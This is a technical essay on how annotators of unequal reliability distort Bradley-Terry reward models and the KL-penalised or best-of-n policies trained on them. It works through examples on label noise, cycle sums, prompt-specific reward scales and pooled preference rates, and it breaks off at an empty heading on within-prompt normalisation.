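# Annotators of unequal reliability in pooled preference data

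## How comparisons become rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers show people responses to the same prompt, usually two at a time, and ask which is best. They fit a numerical score, the reward, to these choices, and then train the language model to write responses with a high reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the method to train GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to summarize articles and to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style. RLHF has since become a standard stage of language model training.

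Some annotators know the subject and read both responses closely, while others hurry or guess. AI judges often replace people and also make errors, so "annotator" here means any source of labels, human or machine. Reward fitting normally treats all labels as if they came from one source with one error rate. How much harm this does depends on how comparisons become a reward and how that reward shapes the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

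### What a comparison records

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. In the prompt, a user asks who the South African president is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response gives Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and includes advice to check a recent source. The label marks the longer response as preferred. A full record of such a comparison contains the prompt, the two responses, the label, and the annotator's identity.

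Some datasets include much more information. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the labels came from 227 annotators, who also marked whether their preference was clear or slight and judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. The dataset also records the time they spent.

Little information about individual annotators reaches training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual format as a triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response, with no place for the annotator. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, observes that almost everyone reduces graded judgments to such chosen and rejected pairs. Released datasets often lack annotator identities too. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare groups of annotators but could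 not use HelpSteer2, which contains only aggregated scores without identities. PRISM was also unsuitable because each conversation has a single participant, so no two people judged the same item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five annotations per sample but kept only the three that agreed most, which removes much of the evidence about who is unreliable. The *ResponseRank* experiments imitated ordinary practice on MultiPref by drawing one of the four labels at random for each comparison.

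### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y). For two responses A and B, the reward gap is Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns this gap into a probability:

P(A preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap Δ of 0 gives a 50% probability of preferring A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Δ equals the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of preferring A to the probability of preferring B.

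To fit the reward, developers search for the function r under which the observed labels are most probable. If y⁺ᵢ is the preferred and y⁻ᵢ the rejected response in comparison i, the quantity to maximize is the log likelihood

Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, y⁺ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y⁻ᵢ) )

In practice r is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a given response typically appears in only one comparison. With N responses there are N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate each reward separately. The fit works only because responses share features, so what the model learns from one pair carries over to others.

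Sun and colleagues also describe one possible source of the randomness: each response has a definite reward, an annotator adds a personal error to each of the two rewards, and the response with the higher total is labeled as preferred. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with the same scale throughout, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Gaussian errors lead to the similar Thurstone model. Both derivations assume that all errors have the same scale, which is unlikely to hold for a mixed group of annotators.

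### A slope for the annotator

A single extra number relaxes it. Let γ, the slope, multiply the reward gap:

P(A preferred) = σ(γΔ)

An annotator with a slope γ of zero is equally likely to pick either response. As the slope grows, the annotator picks the better response more often. Many authors prefer the inverse, the noise temperature τ = 1/γ, which is high when labels are noisy. Liu and colleagues describe an annotator-specific slope as a common way to model differences in reliability, though it assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every kind of prompt.

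Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a convenient illustration. Take a pair that an annotator labels correctly 90% of the time at τ = 1. The odds of a correct label are 9 to 1, so the log odds, and hence the gap, are ln 9, or about 2.2. At τ = 2 the log odds fall to 1.1, the odds to 3 to 1, and the annotator is right 75% of the time. The same formula gives the chance of a correct label for other gaps and temperatures:

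| Noise temperature | Gap 1.1 | Gap 2.2 | Gap 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| τ = 2 | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| τ = 4 | 57% | 63% | 75% |

The figure of 75% appears three times, wherever the gap divided by the temperature is 1.1. The likelihood depends only on the product γΔ, so the gap and the slope can't be estimated separately from the labels, however many there are. Doubling every reward and halving the slope leaves every probability unchanged. An annotator who reads carefully but sees only close pairs can therefore produce exactly the same statistics as a careless one who sees pairs of very different quality.

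Xing (2026) makes the same point about attention in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. A comparison may be hard because the two responses are nearly equal in value, or because the difference is large but takes close attention to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both cases produce labels near 50–50, so the ordinary model estimates a small difference in value for both.

Developers usually set the slope to 1 by convention, which measures reward in units of the annotator's noise. If the true slope is γ and the true reward gap is Δ, the fitted gap is γΔ. With one annotator, or many who share a slope, this scales every gap by the same factor, so the ranking of responses does not change.

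### From reward to policy

Training the policy to maximize the fitted reward alone tends to go wrong, because the policy drifts toward odd responses on which the reward model is inaccurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the language model as it stood before this stage:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − λ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The KL coefficient λ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to preserve variety in the output and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent, since they had asked people to judge only style.

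This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula can be checked by moving the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective for a single prompt into λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

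For two responses, the formula implies that the policy's odds of producing A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(Δ/λ). Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so it changes neither the preference probabilities nor the policy. Rescaling the rewards doesn't affect the fit to the labels if the slope changes to match, but it does change the policy if λ stays the same.

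If the reference model is equally likely to produce either response in the earlier pair with a gap of 2.2, the policy trained on the true reward with λ = 1 favors the better response by 9 to 1. If all the annotators have τ = 2, the fitted gap is 1.1 and the odds fall to 3 to 1. Setting λ to 0.5 restores the odds to 9 to 1, and it also returns every other pair, on any prompt, to its odds under the true reward. In general, a fitted reward of γr with a KL coefficient of γλ gives the same policy as the true reward with λ.

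Developers may make this correction without thinking about annotators. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's output, which removes any common factor. In some experiments they also adjusted the KL coefficient during training until the KL divergence reached a chosen target. A common slope is therefore harmless once λ suits it, except that developers must pay for more labels when the labels are noisy. By Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better grows as 1/(γΔ)², so halving the slope requires roughly four times as many.

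Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x). The Z(x) terms cancel in a comparison, so λ times the difference between the two log ratios can replace the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model. Training then adjusts the policy directly to maximize log σ(βm), where m is the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one and β is the DPO coefficient. The original version assumes a slope of 1, which makes β equal to the KL coefficient. With a general slope, β = γλ = λ/τ. Kruzhilov (2026) derives this relation from the annotators' noise scale in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Trying different values of β cannot by itself separate a change in label noise from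 a change in the strength of the penalty.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators would sometimes disagree even if they were all equally reliable. Two people who each have a 90% chance of choosing the better response will give different labels 18% of the time, and at 75% they will differ 37.5% of the time. High disagreement therefore doesn't prove that annotators differ in reliability. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time, though the scale allows ties, so not all of these disagreements were over opposite winners. The researchers who ran the GPT-2 experiments, and who presumably understood the task, agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%.

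Annotators may also have unequal slopes, meaning that they agree about which response is better but differ in how reliably they pick it, with most of their errors on close pairs. Xing found that slopes varied sixfold between people in a set of perceptual comparisons. A slope does not describe every kind of inconsistency. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority judgment of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, whereas a low slope only moves the log odds toward zero.

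Label flipping, by contrast, produces errors at the same rate however obvious the answer. An annotator with a flip rate of 10% reports the wrong label in one comparison out of ten. Someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the items and is right on the rest has the same flip rate. As the gap doubles from 2.2 to 4.4, an annotator with τ = 1 goes from 90% to 99% correct, while the one who flips labels stays at 90%. *Users as Annotators* (2025) raises the problem for labels from ordinary chatbot users, who have no incentive to answer carefully. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites reports of preference noise above 20% in many datasets, a figure that does not distinguish flips from low slopes.

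Annotators may also disagree because they hold different values. Each then has their own reward function, and neither label is an error. The taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), based on a manual reading of cases in two datasets, includes disagreements over length, format, personal taste, and when a model should refuse a request. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) included such differences by design, instructing 3,603 people in five countries to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that shapes annotators' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. More careful labeling does not remove this kind of disagreement, because two people who want opposite things disagree more consistently the more reliable they are. Distinguishing them from noisy annotators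 requires separate tests.

Unequal slopes are the central difficulty, because retuning λ no longer works. Suppose that one annotator has τ = 1 and another has τ = 2. For a pair with a gap of 2.2, the first annotator's labels imply a gap of 2.2 and the second's imply a gap of 1.1. If λ is the right coefficient for a reward fitted to the first annotator, λ/2 is right for one fitted to the second. A pooled fit ignores annotator identities and produces a single reward, whose gaps depend on which annotator labeled which pairs. If the noisier annotator labeled most of the medical prompts and the more reliable one most of the coding prompts, any λ that suits the coding prompts will keep the policy too close to the reference model on the medical ones.

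## What one reward scale learns from mixed labels

Suppose all annotators share one true reward and differ only in their slopes. If a project sends each comparison to a randomly chosen annotator, the fit can keep the responses in the right order but gets the distances between them wrong. If the noise varies from pair to pair, the fit can also put the responses in the wrong order. If the noise varies from prompt to prompt, each prompt gets its own scale.

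### An average of logistic curves

With random assignment, let annotator k have slope γₖ and supply a share wₖ of the labels on every pair. The pooled preference rate is the share of labels that favor A over B when the true gap is Δ:

P̄(Δ) = Σₖ wₖ σ(γₖΔ)

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the rate in the same way for annotators whose rewards may differ arbitrarily. Unequal slopes are the special case in which each annotator's reward is a multiple of a shared one. The pooled log odds are

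L(Δ) = ln[ P̄(Δ) / (1 − P̄(Δ)) ]

A single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these rates at every gap only if L(Δ) is proportional to Δ, and with unequal slopes it never is. Near zero, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, so L initially rises at the mean slope, γ̄ = Σₖ wₖγₖ, and if it were a straight line it would be γ̄Δ. But the logistic function bends downward for positive arguments, so the average of σ(γₖΔ) is smaller than σ(γ̄Δ), and L lies below that line at every positive gap. At large gaps the reliable annotators are almost never wrong, so nearly all errors come from the noisiest annotator, and L's slope falls toward that annotator's.

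If a careful annotator with a slope of 2 and a careless one with a slope of 0.2 label equally often, their mean slope is 1.1.

| True gap | Careful annotator correct | Careless annotator correct | Pooled rate | Pooled log odds | Log odds per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 52.5% | 62.8% | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 59.9% | 79.0% | 1.33 | 0.66 |
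| 4 | 99.97% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 1.69 | 0.42 |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 83.2% | 91.6% | 2.39 | 0.30 |

Pooling compresses large gaps much more than small ones. As the true gap grows from 1 to 8, the log odds grow only from 0.92 to 2.39.

Suppose three responses have true rewards A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. The pooled log odds are 0.92 for A over B and 0.92 for B over C, so a single reward scale that matched both would need 1.84 for A over C, but the pooled value is 1.33. The cycle sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.921 + 0.921 − 1.327, or about 0.52. Any assignment of rewards has a cycle sum of zero, so none can reproduce all three numbers. The inconsistency comes entirely from mixing the two annotators' labels, because each annotator's log odds have a cycle sum of zero. They are 2, 2 and 4 for the careful annotator and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 for the careless one.

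Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that a nonzero cycle sum sets a lower bound on the misfit of any scalar reward, and that this bound grows with the square of the cycle sum. Their example is a Condorcet cycle, in which two thirds of the labels favor the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Its cycle sum is 3 ln 2, about 2.08. Unequal slopes produce a milder problem, since the majority is right about every pair. If the three pairs are equally common, the best single reward predicts 68% for the neighboring pairs, compared with 72% in the labels, and 82% for A over C, compared with 79%. This misfit raises the average loss by only about half a percent, so a developer who watches the validation loss is unlikely to notice it.

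### The ceiling from random labels

The extreme case is an annotator with a slope of zero. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses a model with slopes between −1 and 1, in which a slope of 0 describes a "spammer" who labels at random. If half the labels come from such people and half from annotators with slope γ, the pooled rate is

P̄(Δ) = 1/4 + σ(γΔ)/2

Even if the reliable annotators never make a mistake, the pooled labels can't favor the better response more than 75% of the time. That is odds of 3 to 1, so the pooled log odds can't exceed ln 3, about 1.10. If the reliable half have a slope of 2, a true gap of 1 gives pooled log odds of 0.80, a gap of 2 gives 1.05, and a gap of 4 gives 1.10. Once a response is clearly worse, a larger gap barely changes the labels.

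More generally, if a share q of the labels are coin flips, the ceiling is ln[(2 − q)/q]. This is 2.20 when a fifth of the labels are coin flips and 2.94 when a tenth are. Because a coin flip is wrong half the time, a share q of coin flips has the same effect as flipping q/2 of the labels. A flip rate of f therefore gives a ceiling of ln[(1 − f)/f].

The ceiling applies to the log odds of each pair, but the fitted reward gap between two responses can exceed it when both are also compared with a third. Suppose that half the labels are coin flips and the other half are always right, and that A is better than B and B is better than C. The better response then wins 75% of the comparisons in every pair, which is a log odds of 1.10. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit puts A and B 0.76 apart, B and C 0.76 apart, and A and C 1.51 apart. The fit is the same whether the true gaps are 5 and 5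 or 5 and 50, because the labels preserve the order of the responses but not their spacing.

Negative slopes are worse. An "adversarial" annotator with a slope of −1 exactly cancels one with a slope of 1, because σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ) = 1. In an equal mixture of the two, annotators choose the higher-reward response 50% of the time at every reward gap Δ, so the fitted reward is the same for every response.

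### When the order survives

Random assignment has one great advantage, which follows from the equations that define the fit. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between responses i and j, and P̄ᵢⱼ the share that i wins. Setting the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to rᵢ to zero gives

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ [ P̄ᵢⱼ − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) ] = 0

If every pair has the same number of comparisons, nᵢⱼ cancels, and each response's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so the fit ranks responses by their average win rates, which voting theorists call Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof and traces the underlying identity to Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

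When annotators are assigned to pairs at random, every pair shares the same curve P̄, which rises with the true gap as long as no annotator's slope is negative and at least one is positive. If A is truly better than B, A beats every third response more often than B does, and A wins more than half of its comparisons with B. A therefore has the higher average win rate and gets the higher fitted reward, however unequal the annotators are. Developers often add a penalty on large rewards to keep the fit finite. Procaccia and colleagues show that each observed win rate then equals the predicted win rate plus a constant times the reward. That sum still rises with the reward, so the penalty doesn't change the order.

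The fitted rewards distort the true relative spacing. This does not show in the symmetric example with A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, where the fitted gaps between neighbors are both 0.77 and a common factor could explain them. If A is 4 instead, the true gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C, but the fitted gaps are 1.28 and 0.74, a ratio of only 1.7.

The fitted spacing also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. In the earlier example, A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, so the two true gaps are equal. If many near-copies of C are added, comparisons with C dominate the fit, which places A about 1.33 above C and B about 0.92 above it, leaving only 0.41 between A and B. With many near-copies of A instead, the gap between A and B approaches 0.92 and the gap between B and C approaches 0.41. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, duplicates would make no difference given enough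 labels. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, in general, the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates, and language models readily produce many versions of the same answer.

Even the order of the fitted rewards depends on each response facing roughly the same mix of opponents, though equal counts are not strictly necessary. Suppose four responses have true rewards A = 3, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, and the careful and careless annotators share the labeling of every pair equally. The dataset compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. These pairs form no loop, so the fit matches all three log odds exactly. It places C at 0.92, B at 1.84, and A at 1.53. B comes out above A because the dataset compares A with D directly, and the mixed labels compress that one large gap more than the two smaller gaps that separate B from D.

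Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) reach a similar conclusion about Elo ratings in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* Elo updates a Bradley-Terry fit after each game and is now also used to rank language models. When the players have a true order but the results do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, Elo recovers the order under uniform matchmaking but can lose it under arbitrary matchmaking.

Preference datasets are far from uniform, and the reward model's reliance on shared features creates a further risk. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that applies when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. On some datasets, the fitted model ranks two responses in the wrong order even though every annotator prefers the same one. The proof that order is preserved assumes that each response can have any reward, independently of the rest. For a real reward model, that proof describes a favorable limit and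 doesn't guarantee the order of any particular pair.

### When noise varies from pair to pair

Random assignment gives every pair the same mix of annotators. Often the mix differs. A project may send long answers to some people and short ones to others, or annotators may examine some pairs less closely. Xing analyzes this case by giving each pair its own slope, so that the log odds of i over j are

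ℓᵢⱼ = γᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

where R is the true reward. Xing proves that a single reward can match all the log odds if and only if the cycle sum is zero around every loop of comparisons. One direction is simple arithmetic. If ℓᵢⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ on every pair, then each reward enters the sum around a loop once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels. For the other direction, give one response a reward of zero and find the reward of any other by adding up the log odds along a path between them. Different paths agree exactly when the loops sum to zero.

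A common slope passes this test because it multiplies everything by the same number. Slopes that differ between pairs generally fail it. Xing finds cyclic inconsistencies beyond sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. A wrong reward can also pass the test. If annotators share a preference for concise answers, each response gets a bonus that cancels around every loop, and the fit treats that bonus as part of the reward.

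Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model whether or not the cycle sums are zero. Xing's second result describes what they get. When the log odds are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and the likelihood equations turn into those of weighted least squares. The fit approximately minimizes

Σ ρᵢⱼ [ ℓᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ) ]²

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and ρᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons on pair i, j. In geometric terms, the fit projects the observed log odds onto the nearest set that some reward can produce. It discards the rest.

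Xing's example shows how badly this can go. The true rewards are again A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, with equally many comparisons of each pair. For a small number ε, the log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. The corresponding slopes are ε, ε/2 and 5ε. The majority is right about every pair. With C's reward fixed at zero, the least-squares equations are

2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε

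The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, which ranks B above A. Xing reports that the reversal also holds at moderate values such as ε = 0.4. At that value, annotators choose correctly 60%, 60% and 88% of the time, and solving the likelihood equations exactly gives r_A ≈ 0.98 and r_B ≈ 1.11.

The cause is that the labeled differences around the cycle sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three pairs, 5ε/3 each. A leads B by only ε in the labels, so the correction turns the lead into a deficit of 2ε/3. Because the model has one slope, it treats a faint preference as a small difference. The clear labels on B and C therefore place B far above C, while the faint labels on A and C place A only slightly above C.

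For three equally common pairs with small log odds, the same arithmetic shows that the fit ranks B above A whenever 2ℓ_AB + ℓ_AC is less than ℓ_BC. The careful and careless annotators from earlier can produce this ranking. If the careless one labels both comparisons that involve A and the careful one labels B against C, the log odds are 0.2, 0.4 and 2, and the exact fit gives A about 0.92 and B about 1.18. When the same two people shared every pair equally, the fit put A first.

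The outcome also depends on how often the dataset includes each pair. In Xing's example, if comparisons of A with B are more than twice as common as those of each other pair, the least-squares solution ranks A first again, even though the responses and annotators are the same. Another possible remedy is to collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that this common practice makes the fit rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which would also put A first here. But it requires enough labels per pair for the majority to be reliable, and it discards the information in the preference rates about the size of each gap.

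### When annotators are matched to prompts

Projects have good reasons to match annotators to topics: a question about drug interactions should go to someone with medical training. Preference labels compare responses to the same prompt, so no loop of comparisons runs from one prompt to another. If all the labels on prompt x come from annotators with slope γ(x), every cycle sum is zero. A sufficiently flexible reward model can then match every preference rate exactly, with

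fitted gap on prompt x = a(x) · Δ

Here a(x) is the prompt scale factor, which equals γ(x) in this simple case. Doubling the noise temperature halves the fitted gaps, as in the example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, but here only on the affected prompt.

The reward model orders the responses to each prompt correctly but gets the relative sizes of gaps across prompts wrong. Suppose the careful annotator labels the coding prompts and the careless one labels the medical prompts. A true gap of 1 between two programs becomes a fitted gap of 2, while a true gap of 5 between two pieces of medical advice becomes a fitted gap of 1. The reward model treats a minor coding flaw as twice as important as a serious medical error. Tests that check only which response has the higher reward can't detect this, and neither can cycle sums.

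Projects rarely separate annotators so completely. When both people work on a prompt, the factor also depends on the size of the gap, because the mixture compresses large gaps. For a pair of responses that appears in no loop, the fitted gap equals the pooled log odds, and the factor is as follows:

| Share of labels from the careful annotator | Very small gaps | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
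| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.64 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the careful annotator supplies 80% of the labels on coding prompts and 20% on medical ones, the scales still differ by a factor of about three for small and medium gaps. The table also shows that replacing a fifth of the careful annotator's labels with careless ones cuts the fitted size of a gap of 4 by about two thirds, but that of very small gaps by only 18%.

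The same factor can arise even if all annotators are equally skilled, because some prompts are harder to judge. If every annotator has a low slope on a prompt, a(x) is small for that prompt regardless of who labels it.

### More labels do not remove the error

The distortions above come from the preference rates themselves, so they would remain even with unlimited labels. More data reduces only the random error around the distorted answer.

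Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* by simulating AI judges that compare language models. They drew the models' true scores from a normal distribution and gave each judge a slope. In most of their settings, about two thirds of the slopes lay between roughly 0.4 and 2.7. They simulated comparisons, assigning pairs and judges almost uniformly at random, and computed a 95% confidence interval for each model's score. The smallest setting had 10 models, 5 judges and between 1,600 and 13,000 comparisons. The largest had 100 models, 20 judges and up to 200,000 comparisons. For each combination of setting and number of comparisons, they generated 500 datasets and counted how often the intervals contained the true score.

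When the fit included a slope for each judge, the intervals covered the truth about 95% of the time at every sample size. The pooled model's intervals covered it less often, and their coverage fell as the number of comparisons grew, because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size while the bias stays the same. If the bias equals one standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth 83% of the time. With four times as many labels, the same bias equals two standard errors, and coverage drops to 48%. With sixteen times as many, it drops to 2%.

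Pairs and judges were close to uniform in the simulation, so the argument from average win rates applies and the pooled order converges to the true one. Part of the bias in the scores is a harmless common factor, because Xu and colleagues fix the unit by setting the geometric mean of the slopes to 1, while the pooled fit sets its own unit. The rest is error in the distances between models. The pooled intervals keep narrowing despite this error, so they overstate how precisely those distances are known.

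Even a better estimator cannot recover the true gaps from pooled rates alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, no method can always recover the annotators' average reward from pooled rates. For example, a pooled rate of almost exactly 75% could come from a true gap of 1.1 and two annotators with a slope of 1, or from a true gap of 10, one annotator with a slope of 1 and one who flips a coin. Separate rates for each annotator would distinguish the two cases.

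A larger reward model also has limits. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of a pooled reward into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and it falls as the features become richer. The other comes from cyclic inconsistencies in the pooled rates, and it tends to rise with richer features because distinguishing more responses creates more comparisons that no single reward can reconcile. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and judgments of chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

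Pooling is easiest to defend when labels are scarce. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets they tested, from chess games to votes on language models. But on several of these datasets, including chess, tennis and Go, Elo and similar ratings that give each player a single number predicted results better than more flexible models. The flexible models had less bias but needed more games per player to estimate their extra parameters, and they predicted better in simulations with many games per player. These models did not include annotator slopes, but the same trade-off applies. With few labels per annotator, random error can outweigh the bias from pooling.

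## What the distortion does under a KL penalty

If reliable annotators label the coding prompts and noisy ones label the medical prompts, the learned reward has a different scale for each set. Policy training then balances this reward against a KL penalty with the same coefficient λ for all prompts.

### A different penalty on each prompt

Putting the learned reward a(x)·r(x, y) into the closed-form solution gives

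π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( a(x) r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

This is the policy that the true reward would produce with a KL coefficient of λ/a(x). The objective leads to the same conclusion, because on a single prompt

a(x) E[r] − λ KL = a(x) · { E[r] − (λ/a(x)) KL }

and the positive factor in front has no influence on which policy is best. Each prompt therefore has its own effective KL coefficient, λ/a(x). The effective penalty is weak where the labels are reliable and strong where they are noisy.

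In this example, a coding prompt has a = 2, the careful annotator's slope, and a medical prompt has a = 0.2, the careless annotator's slope. Each prompt has two responses that the reference model is equally likely to produce, and the true reward gap between them is 1. The policy's log odds of giving the better response are a(x)/λ, which at λ = 0.5 is 4 on the coding prompt and 0.4 on the medical one. On the coding prompt, the policy gives the better response with probability 0.98, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.60 nats (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). On the medical prompt, the probability is 0.60 and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. With the true reward, the probability would be 0.88 and the KL divergence 0.33 nats on both prompts.

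| λ | Coding: better response | Coding: KL | Medical: better response | Medical: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | over 0.9999 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | over 0.9999 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Retuning λ doesn't help, because it moves both prompts in the same direction. The coding prompt reaches the intended 0.88 at λ = 1, and the medical prompt reaches it at λ = 0.1. At every λ, the log odds on the coding prompt are ten times those on the medical prompt. Adjusting λ during training to hit a target average KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments, doesn't help either, since the coding prompt accounts for 97% of the total KL at λ = 0.5.

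The policy at λ = 0.5 divides its KL unequally between the two prompts and picks the better response 79% of the time, averaged over both. With the same total KL divided equally, it would do so 87% of the time.

The policy also inherits the reversed priorities from the earlier example, where a minor coding flaw had a true gap of 1 but a learned gap of 2, and a serious medical error had a true gap of 5 but a learned gap of 1. At λ = 0.5, the policy produces the flaw 2% of the time and the error 12% of the time. Under the true reward, it would produce the flaw 12% of the time and the error about once in 22,000 responses.

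These figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum on every prompt. In practice, training usually stops before then, and a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on coding prompts carries over to medical ones to some extent.

### Large gaps within one prompt

Mixing annotators on the same prompt causes a separate problem because it compresses large gaps more than small ones. Suppose the careful and the careless annotator each provide half the labels, and a prompt has three responses. A is the best, B is slightly worse (a gap of 1), and C is dangerous (a gap of 8). The dataset compares B and C only with A, so the learned gaps equal the pooled log odds, which are 0.92 for B and 2.39 for C.

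With the true reward, λ = 1 and an even reference model, the policy produces C about once in 4,000 responses. With the pooled reward, setting λ to 0.92 restores the correct odds between A and B, but the policy then produces C once in 19 responses. Lowering λ to 0.30 restores the correct odds between A and C, but the policy then produces A 22 times as often as B, instead of 2.7 times. This reduces variety and increases the KL divergence from the reference model, even though B is nearly as good as A.

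Random labels make this worse. If half the labels are coin flips, the pooled log odds cannot exceed ln 3. When each bad response is compared only with A, training at λ = 1 can then reduce its odds relative to A by at most a factor of three, however harmful it is. A reference model that rarely produces such a response gives some protection, since the policy starts from the reference model's odds.

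Halpern and colleagues point out that a small λ also magnifies errors in the learned reward. An error of 0.2 in a reward gap changes the policy's odds by 22% at λ = 1 and by a factor of 7.4 at λ = 0.1. This matters most when the learned order is wrong. In Xing's three-response example, with clear labels on one pair and faint labels on the others, the fit put the second-best response ahead of the best by slightly more than 0.1. At λ = 0.05, the policy therefore favors the second-best response over the best by more than 10 to 1.

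### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. The reference model generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Multiplying all the rewards on a prompt by the positive factor a(x) doesn't change which response is kept, and neither does compressing large gaps, as long as the order stays the same. In the two-response example, best-of-4 returns the better response unless all four samples are the worse one, so it returns the better response 94% of the time on both the coding prompt and the medical prompt.

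The distance from the reference model is also independent of a(x). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the conventional formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which assumes that ties are rare. It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 on any prompt, whether its labels were reliable or not.

The drawback of this equal treatment is that best-of-n can't apply more pressure where the stakes are higher. Errors in the ranking of responses also affect its choice, and noisy labels cause more of these errors when data are limited. Soft versions of best-of-n, which draw a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, depend on a(x) again.

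### Normalizing rewards within a prompt

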